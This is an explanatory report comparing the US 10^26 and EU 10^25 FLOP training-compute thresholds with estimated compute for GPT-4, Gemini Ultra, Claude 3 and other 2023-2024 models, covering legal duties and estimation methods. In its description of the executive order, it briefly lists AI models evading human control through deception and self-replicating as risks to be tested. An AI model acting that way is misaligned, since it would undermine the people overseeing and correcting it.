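# The 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds compared with the frontier AI models of 2023 and 2024

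## What did the two thresholds require, and of whom?

In late 2023 the United States and the European Union both decided to single out AI models for oversight by the amount of computation used to train them. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 requiring companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That December, European negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It treats a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. Outside estimates place OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023 and the leading model of its time, between the two thresholds.

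The rules attached to the two thresholds are harder to compare than the numbers. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP required companies to send information to the government. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP requires them to test the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft, though they may contest the classification. The two sets of duties never applied at the same time.

### Counting operations

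An AI model of the kind behind chatbots is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them repeatedly as the model processes examples, mostly text cut into short pieces called tokens. The adjustments use ordinary arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, which computers store in floating-point format. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

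A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. About two are for running the token through the model (a multiplication and an addition), and about four are for working out how each parameter should change. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is just over the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one.

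The figure 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, or ten trillion trillion, and 10^26 is ten times as large, or a hundred trillion trillion. A developer who had just reached 10^25 would have to repeat the entire training run nine more times to reach 10^26.

FLOP here means a count of operations. Engineers use nearly the same abbreviation for hardware speed, measured in operations per second. The difference matters because the American order sets limits of both kinds.

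Lawmakers are worried about capability, but nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. They turned to training compute because capability tends to rise with it, and because a developer, which has to pay for the chips and electricity, can calculate it before release and usually before training starts. Compute is also a single number that a company can work out from its own records, without disputes over which test to run. It is still only a proxy for capability, so both governments added other provisions alongside their thresholds.

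### The US trigger

The reporting duties are in section 4.2 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). They rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to impose the duties within 90 days, by 28 January 2024.

The order's requirements applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. Its definition of that term contained no compute figure. The definition covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of applications, that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it easier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological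 or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards against misuse.

Such a definition is hard to apply to a finished model and harder still to a planned one. The order therefore had the Secretary of Commerce set, and regularly update, technical conditions for deciding which models and computing clusters the duties covered. Until the Secretary did so, default conditions applied, including the 10^26 threshold. The Biden administration counted "integer or floating-point operations" towards it, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. For the large models of 2023 and 2024, which developers trained mainly in floating point, the two units give nearly the same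 count.

A lower threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, covered models trained primarily on biological sequence data, meaning the strings of letters that describe DNA, RNA or proteins. These models are usually far smaller than chatbots, so a 10^26 threshold would have missed them. The order does not specify how much biological data makes a model "primarily" biological, but a chatbot whose training text included some genetic sequences was presumably subject to the higher threshold. It is also unclear how the lower threshold fits the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which calls for tens of billions of parameters, since a biological model can pass 10^23 operations with far fewer. The default conditions refer to "any model" above the thresholds, which suggests that a low parameter count would not have exempted a developer.

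The cluster line concerned machines, whoever trained on them and whatever they trained. Companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. A cluster qualified if it met all of these conditions:

- its machines stood together in a single datacenter;
- a network of over 100 gigabits per second connected them;
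- its theoretical maximum for training AI was 10^20 operations per second.

The cluster threshold is a speed. A cluster running at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, and at 40 per cent of it the same number of operations would take about 29 days. The threshold therefore covered sites where a developer could complete a reportable training run in roughly a month, and owners had to report these sites even if nobody used them for such a run.

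A company with a model above a threshold had to give the government several kinds of information on an ongoing basis. It had to describe its training activities and the physical and digital security around them. It had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights and how it protected them, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and describe what it had done to meet safety objectives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model replicating itself.

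The reporting duty covered more than finished models. The first item on the list includes "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training. However, the default threshold applies to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read alone, those words would make the duty begin only when training ended, and the reference to planned activities would have almost no effect. The sensible reading is that a company planning a run above the threshold had to report the plan and keep reporting during the run.

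The order created little more than a reporting duty. Section 4.2 did not require a licence, set a pass mark for the tests or create a power to hold back a release. Its wording leaves open whether the duty to report test results implied a duty to run the tests.

The same section also uses the 10^26 figure in a part about cloud computing. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The default test there was stricter because a model had to both exceed 10^26 operations and be trained on a cluster that met the order's threshold for clusters.

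President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023).

### The EU presumption

The EU rule has two tiers, and the lower one covers every general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The definition that *Recital 97* of the Act refers to covers models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The *General FAQ* on the guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, uses a working test of 10^23 FLOP together with the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. The Commission allows exceptions, so a model that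 meets the test can fall outside the definition and one that doesn't can fall within it. The US threshold for biological models is also 10^23 FLOP, but the two are unrelated.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers in this lower tier must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models under free and open-source licences are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use.

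The upper tier is for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative computation.

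Article 51(2) creates a legal presumption that shifts the burden of proof from the Commission to the provider. Exceeding the compute threshold is enough to trigger the presumption, so the Commission does not have to demonstrate, model by model, that a system is among the most capable in the world. The threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, which is the total across all stages of a model's training, so a provider cannot split one large run into several smaller ones and measure each separately. The American order has no equivalent word.

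According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". A company that has booked the computers for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP already knows this, so the European rule can apply to planned training, as the American one did. But it covers only models intended for the EU market, since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Placing a model on the market includes offering access over the internet. In the Commission's reading, it can also include using a model only internally, if the use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. The rules apply to providers that place models on the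 EU market, whether or not they are established there, according to a set of questions and answers from the Commission.

With its notification, the provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing, under Article 52, that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The European Commission allows the provider to argue either that the model cannot do what the most advanced models can or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a company that waits for an answer before starting its safety work risks breaching them.

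The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if it is as powerful as those above the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. According to the European Commission, the criteria include test results, the number of users, how far the model can scale and what tools it has access to. A provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must keep a public list of all models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

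The American order had no counterpart to either mechanism. A company above 10^26 operations had no procedure for arguing its way out of the reporting duty, and officials could not bring in a particular model below the line except by rewriting the technical conditions for everyone. For a duty to send in reports this was tolerable. Much more hangs on a European classification, as the list of duties in *Article 55* makes plain. A provider of a model with systemic risk must:

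- evaluate the model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at the level of the whole Union;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

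The duties for models with systemic risk come on top of those for all general-purpose models. Open-source providers also lose their exemption, because under the European Commission text of Article 53 it does not apply to models with systemic risk. A developer that gives its weights away can therefore move from the lightest treatment in the Act to the heaviest by crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, and those that use another method must convince the Commission that it is adequate.

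These requirements mostly don't apply to companies that adapt somebody else's model. Under the guidelines, the European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that would mean more than 10^25 FLOP of further training, which very few firms could afford.

### When the duties applied

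The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, its chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines. For the following year, providers had legal duties, but the Commission could not yet punish a breach. The AI Office spent that year receiving information and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies.

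Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists powers that go well beyond anything in section 4.2 of the American order. The AI Office can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

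*Article 111* gives providers of general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 a later deadline to comply, 2 August 2027. That covers GPT-4 and nearly all the other models of 2023 and 2024, except any that first reached the EU market after the cut-off. In December 2026 the deadline was still eight months away. AI companies replace their models quickly, so some of these models will probably leave the market before the duties apply.

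The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the 10^25 presumption, the duties attached to it and the 2027 deadline for older models unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules cover a separate category, based on how people use a system, such as in a product's safety functions.

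Trump revoked the American order more than six months before the first European duties took effect, so no developer ever had to satisfy both rules at once. Any comparison of how the two thresholds applied to GPT-4 is therefore partly hypothetical.

| | US trigger | EU presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^25 floating-point operations, cumulative over training |
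| Legal effect | Company must report to the federal government; no rebuttal | Model counts as posing systemic risk unless the provider rebuts this; Commission can also designate models below the line |
| Duties | Report training plans and activities, security, possession of weights and red-team results | Notify within two weeks; evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
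| Dates | Signed 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |

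## How much computation did GPT-4 and its contemporaries use, and how is it known?

OpenAI did not publish the training compute of GPT-4. Its technical report, as quoted on the LifeArchitect page *GPT 4*, contains no details of "hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, or similar". OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Inflection AI gave a round number for Inflection-2, and Meta published a figure for Llama 3.1 405B. For the other leading models of 2023 and 2024, there are only outsiders' estimates, and most of those in circulation come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of AI models.

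### Counting from parameters and data

Where a developer reports the size of a model and the amount of training data, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives an answer directly. If the model goes over the same text twice, the tokens count twice. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

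Meta's own paper gives the same total, according to the entry in *Compute-intensive models*, the part of the database that covers the largest systems. Few other figures from the period are as reliable. The total puts Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the database, recommends this method wherever the information exists. It warns that for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks of parameters, the formula should count only the parameters that are active for a given token. GPT-4 is apparently one of these models. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters and used only some of them at a time.

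The difference between total and active parameters is large enough to matter for the thresholds. By a secondhand account, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model using a trillion parameters for every token would need 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three quarters of the American threshold of 10^26. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25, which would imply about 270 billion active parameters. An outsider who knows only the total parameter count of such a model can easily overestimate its training compute by a factor of about four.

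### Counting from the hardware

The other main method estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the number of seconds they ran, the peak speed of each chip, and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieved. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so utilisation in large runs is usually between 30 and 50 per cent.

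For GPT-4, the database lists 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives a training time of 90 to 100 days and assumes arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion such operations per second. The utilisation figure, 32 to 36 per cent, comes from SemiAnalysis's account of the run, which Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens* reproduces. With the midpoints of both ranges, 95 days and 34 per cent, the calculation is:

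25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate of GPT-4's training compute ranges from 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming the shortest run and lowest utilisation, to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming the longest run and highest utilisation. Epoch AI's central estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and SemiAnalysis's is 2.15 × 10^25. SemiAnalysis attributes the low utilisation partly to hardware failures, which kept forcing OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model.

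These numbers agree closely, but they are not independent. Epoch AI describes its GPT-4 figure as a rough estimate based on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP from another author, which may also come from the same leak. If the leaked number of chips was wrong, every estimate that relies on it is wrong too.

Epoch AI provides one rough outside check by extrapolating from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training. Epoch AI found that training compute for leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, the largest model of March 2023 would have used between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4 falls inside that range, so it is plausible for its date, but this check is too rough to detect an error of a factor of two.

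The two methods do not always agree, even when a developer is open about its work. Meta trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 70B, on about 15 trillion tokens and reported using 7 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. The first method gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The second, at an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, gives 1.0 × 10^25, or 1.6 times as much. The database records the geometric mean of the two, 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. At 43 per cent utilisation, the top of the range that Meta reported for the larger model, the second method alone would put the 70B model slightly above the threshold.

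### GPT-4's position between the thresholds

GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2.1 times the European threshold of 10^25 and about a fifth of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26, OpenAI would have had to run the same 25,000 chips at the same rate for about fifteen months instead of three.

The database gives a 90 per cent interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP for this estimate. The bottom of the interval is just under the European threshold of 10^25, and the top is less than half the American threshold of 10^26. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is a natural assumption for an estimate made by multiplying uncertain numbers, there is roughly a nine in ten chance that GPT-4 exceeded the European threshold and less than a one in a thousand chance that it exceeded the American one.

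### Working backwards from test scores

Outsiders did not know the size of many of the models that followed GPT-4, or the hardware used to train them. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) identified GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as the largest models in Epoch AI's data that April. They had no compute estimate for Claude 3 or Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were both already public, and they urged developers to report their compute.

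Epoch AI later filled such gaps by inferring training compute from performance. Its researchers took models whose training compute was known and collected their scores on standard tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. To estimate a model's unknown compute, they read off each curve how much compute its score would normally require, then took the median across the tests.

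The method overstates the compute of recent, efficient models, which score like older, larger ones because developers have learned to get more out of the same compute. To limit this error, the researchers fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. They also left out "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which do a lot of extra computation while answering, so they score higher than their training alone would predict.

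Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the true compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. The individual results are more worrying for anyone who wants to sort models by a threshold:

| Model whose compute the researchers hid | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
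| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used less than 10^25 FLOP, but the method put it well above that. In a further test that hid the whole Llama 3 family, the method also overestimated the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, at 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 6.3 × 10^24. These were the only two models in the tests whose true compute was just below the European threshold.

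This method gives an estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. An error of average size would lower that to 7 × 10^24, below the European threshold of 10^25. The main evidence that the model was above that threshold is Epoch AI's separate note that its training compute was similar to GPT-4's. The estimate for GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10^25, and an average error in either direction would leave it between the two thresholds, at 1.7 × 10^25 or 8.4 × 10^25. GPT-4o would reach the American threshold of 10^26 if its true compute were about 2.6 times the estimate, an error only slightly larger than average. It would fall below the European threshold only if the estimate were about 3.8 times too high.

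Lawmakers chose compute as a stand-in for capability, but these estimates infer compute from capability, so using them to check whether compute tracks capability would be circular. Epoch AI tells researchers in its documentation to exclude the estimates from any analysis of that question.

### The estimates side by side

The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the main models of 2023 and 2024, and for PaLM 2, Google's leading model when GPT-4 was new. Only the figures for Inflection-2 and Llama 3.1 405B come from the developers.

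| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | Confidence grade | Multiple of 10^25 | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Leaked hardware details | Speculative | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | May 2023 | 7.3 × 10^24 | Leaked size and data | Likely | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection AI) | November 2023 | about 10^25 | Developer's round number | Confident | about 1 | about 0.1 |
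| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Guessed hardware set-up and test scores | Speculative | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Reported training cost | Likely | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Test scores | Speculative | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Test scores | Speculative | 3.8 | 0.38 |
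| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores | Speculative | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Developer's figure | Confident | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Developer's comparisons with other models | Confident | 3.0 | 0.30 |

The grades come from the database. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate 90% of the time, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Each grade reflects the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and amount of data), so a compute figure can be more certain than its grade suggests. The "Speculative" range for GPT-4 would run from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the interval given for GPT-4 itself is far narrower.

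An estimate can be rated "Confident" even if the developer never disclosed the figure. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, never gave a total for Grok-2, but it said that Grok-2 took more compute than GPT-4 and that its successor, Grok-3, took around 15 times more than Grok-2. The estimate for Grok-2 is based on those remarks and on public information about the cluster of 100,000 chips on which xAI trained Grok-3.

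Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Converting that cost into operations requires a price per chip-hour and a utilisation rate, so the result is imprecise. Epoch AI used a similar comment about the next model in the series, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to estimate its training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, almost the entire range between the two thresholds.

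In mid-2025, Epoch AI compiled a longer list that includes the same models. It contains 33 publicly disclosed models that Epoch AI estimates were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. To find them, its staff reviewed releases from companies with enough chips for a training run of that size. They also searched leaderboards for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. They did not separately count later versions built on the same underlying model.

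Eighteen of the 33 models came out in 2023 or 2024 and have numerical estimates, all between 1.0 × 10^25 and 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. By these estimates, the leading models of those two years were in the lower half of the range between the thresholds. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP.

The list labels 9 of the estimates "high-precision", 14 "low-precision" and 10 "speculative". These labels don't always match the database's grades. Doubao-pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, is high-precision on the list, but its estimate in the database has the lowest grade and comes from multiplying a speculative parameter count by a speculative amount of data. The note explaining each model's calculation is a better guide to the estimate's reliability than the label.

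### Models on the edge of 10^25

Inflection-2 is the clearest borderline case. Inflection AI announced that it had trained the model on 5,000 H100 chips "for ~10²⁵ FLOPs". The AI Act's presumption applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, and it is impossible to tell from a figure rounded to the nearest power of ten whether Inflection-2 exceeded that threshold. Inflection AI used 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise than 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI does not adjust for precision, and Article 51(2) does not mention an adjustment, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as any other.

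Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40 per cent of the compute of GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed its predecessor, Inflection-2, on a range of tests, so Epoch AI assumed that it had used at least as much compute and entered 1.0 × 10^25. Inflection AI may have assumed a higher figure for GPT-4. If 10^25 FLOP was 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10^25, which is well within the interval.

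Mistral Large, by the French company Mistral AI, is estimated to exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold by about 12 per cent, based on a newspaper report that training cost less than 20 million euros. At 1.90 euros per H100-hour, 20 million euros buys about 10.5 million hours, which at 30 per cent utilisation yield 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP. Each step is reasonable, but the report gave 20 million euros as a ceiling, and a cost of 17.5 million would put the model below the threshold. The hourly price is also uncertain. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated the cost of dozens of training runs in two ways, and found that totals based on rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on hardware wear and electricity.

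The evidence for Metabrain, a model from the oil company Saudi Aramco, is weaker still. A press report gave it 250 billion parameters and "seven trillion data points". The formula gives 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but this estimate has no basis unless a data point is a token.

Epoch AI also found 22 models that it believes used less than 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot confidently rule out that they used more. Some have estimates whose range of uncertainty includes the threshold. Epoch AI had too little information to estimate the others, but suspected they might be over the threshold because of their leaderboard rankings and their developers' resources. Two video generators, Kling and Seedance, are among them. Video models are especially hard to place because they have no standard tests, so Epoch AI used viewers' preferences to compare them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute was slightly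 under 10^25 FLOP.

Estimates of training compute can be very uncertain. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from July 2024, is 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, with a 90 per cent interval from 3.2 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25. Because that interval includes 10^25, an outsider can't say with confidence whether the presumption would apply to the model, though OpenAI probably can.

### Gemini Ultra and the upper threshold

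Only one model of the period came near 10^26 FLOP in anyone's estimate. In August 2023, before Google had released any version of Gemini, Patel and Nishball (2023) forecast in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, a SemiAnalysis article, that Google would reach five times GPT-4's training compute by the end of the year. Five times SemiAnalysis's estimate for GPT-4 is about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold that the Biden administration published two months later.

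Gemini 1.0 Ultra followed that December, and Google did not publish its training compute. Epoch AI seems to have lowered its estimate for the model. According to a secondhand account, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus recorded the estimate as 9 × 10^25 FLOP in February 2024. It was 5 × 10^25 by the time of Epoch AI's article on compute trends, which uses data up to May 2024, and it has not changed since. SemiAnalysis reportedly placed the model at about 7 × 10^25 on a chart in June 2024.

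Careful estimates could differ by a factor of two because nobody outside Google knows how long the training run lasted. The database lists 57,000 of Google's TPU v4 chips, though Epoch AI notes elsewhere that Google did not report precise details. Each chip can perform at most 275 trillion operations per second, so at 40 per cent utilisation the cluster would complete about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a month. Three months of training would give 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the American threshold, and six months would give 9.8 × 10^25, just under it. Epoch AI arrived at its present figure by combining guesses about the hardware with the model's test scores.

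*Data-Centric AI Governance* lists 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.5 and cites Epoch AI's researchers. Epoch AI gives that figure for the earlier Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.6 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the paper's table appears to mix up the two models.

Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (October 2024) listed GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as likely above 10^25 FLOP and stated that no model in its data was believed to exceed 10^26. The 10^25 judgement is very safe for GPT-4, but for Gemini Ultra it is the best interpretation of limited evidence.

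All this concerns models that companies have announced. Rahman and colleagues point out in their 2024 article that a laboratory may train a large model without announcing it. The American duty applied to training rather than release, so an unannounced model could have triggered it without appearing on any public list.

### What belongs in the total

Even someone with access to a developer's records would have to decide which operations to count. The estimates above mostly cover the training run that produced the model, not the trial runs, failed attempts, tests and later adjustments. Cottier and colleagues, drawing on evidence from earlier models and from Meta's infrastructure, estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as the final run. Even at four times, GPT-4 would use 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below the American threshold of 10^26, while Gemini Ultra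 would reach the threshold at two times.

The executive order refers to the computing power used to train a model, which does not obviously include abandoned experiments. The European rule is broader, since it counts "cumulative" computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, quotes the Act's explanation of that word: "activities and methods intended to enhance model capabilities prior to deployment". The study proposes counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the deployed model's parameters, with specific exceptions. This would exclude most failed experiments but include later stages of training.

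Later stages of training probably made little difference to the totals for 2023 and 2024 models. Erben and colleagues report that developers typically spent most of their training compute on pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They cite an estimate that later stages took about 20 per cent of the training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as a sign that this share is growing. If later stages took the same share for GPT-4, its total would be about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, still between the two thresholds.

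Synthetic data is harder to account for. A developer can have a large model write text and then train a smaller one on it. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. If it should, a model that itself took little compute to train could have a total above 10^25 FLOP.

A provider deciding whether it must notify the Commission can estimate its compute much better than Epoch AI can, because it has the logs. The European Commission (2025) describes the two main methods in an annex to its guidelines: one estimates compute from hardware and the other from the model's architecture. Providers may use either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both results, since a large gap between them would point to an error or a false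 declaration. They would use test scores only to pick out models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute.

A margin of 30 per cent is small compared with the uncertainty in the public estimates, and for most of the models in the table it would not change which side of a threshold they fall on. It would still leave unclear whether a model like Inflection-2 exceeded 10^25 FLOP, because an estimate of 1.0 × 10^25 with that margin allows anything from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25.

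## How did officials justify 10^26 and 10^25?

American and European officials justified their thresholds by comparing them with models such as GPT-4, which is usually estimated to have used twice the computation of the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. Unnamed members of the Biden administration said that 10^26 would exclude every existing model but probably cover the next generation. The European Commission has described 10^25 as a way to capture the most advanced existing models. Neither explanation includes a measure of danger, and the executive order, the American rule meant to implement it and the Commission's published answers contain no calculation of the risk that a model poses at either threshold.

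### A threshold above every existing model

The executive order gives no reason for 10^26, its default threshold. The best-known account of its purpose is Henshall (2023), *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, published in TIME two days after Biden signed the order. Henshall reported that, at a virtual briefing before the order came out, an official said the administration had set the threshold so that current models would fall below it but the next generation of leading models would probably exceed it.

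This is a journalist's paraphrase of a listener's account, not a quotation. Henshall got it from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a military-affairs think tank, who attended the briefing. Readers don't know the official's name or what part the official played in choosing the number.

CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, quotes a senior administration official making much the same point. The official said the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and called the measure "a primarily forward-looking action for the next generation of models". The official began with "My understanding is", which sounds like someone passing on a colleague's analysis. The two reports agree, but they may go back to the same person, so they are weaker evidence than two independent sources would be. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI*, by a reporter who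 attended the signing and interviewed White House staff, also put the threshold beyond GPT-4 and within reach of the next models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though in the reporter's own words.

Anyone could have checked the forecast against public numbers. Henshall cited Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 had used a fifth of 10^26 operations, and its finding that the compute used to train AI models was doubling every six months. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about 2.3 doublings, or 14 months. Counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, that gives a date of May 2024, seven months after Biden signed the order. It is not known whether officials did this calculation. The first model on Epoch AI's list to reach 10^26, Grok-3, came out after Trump had revoked the order.

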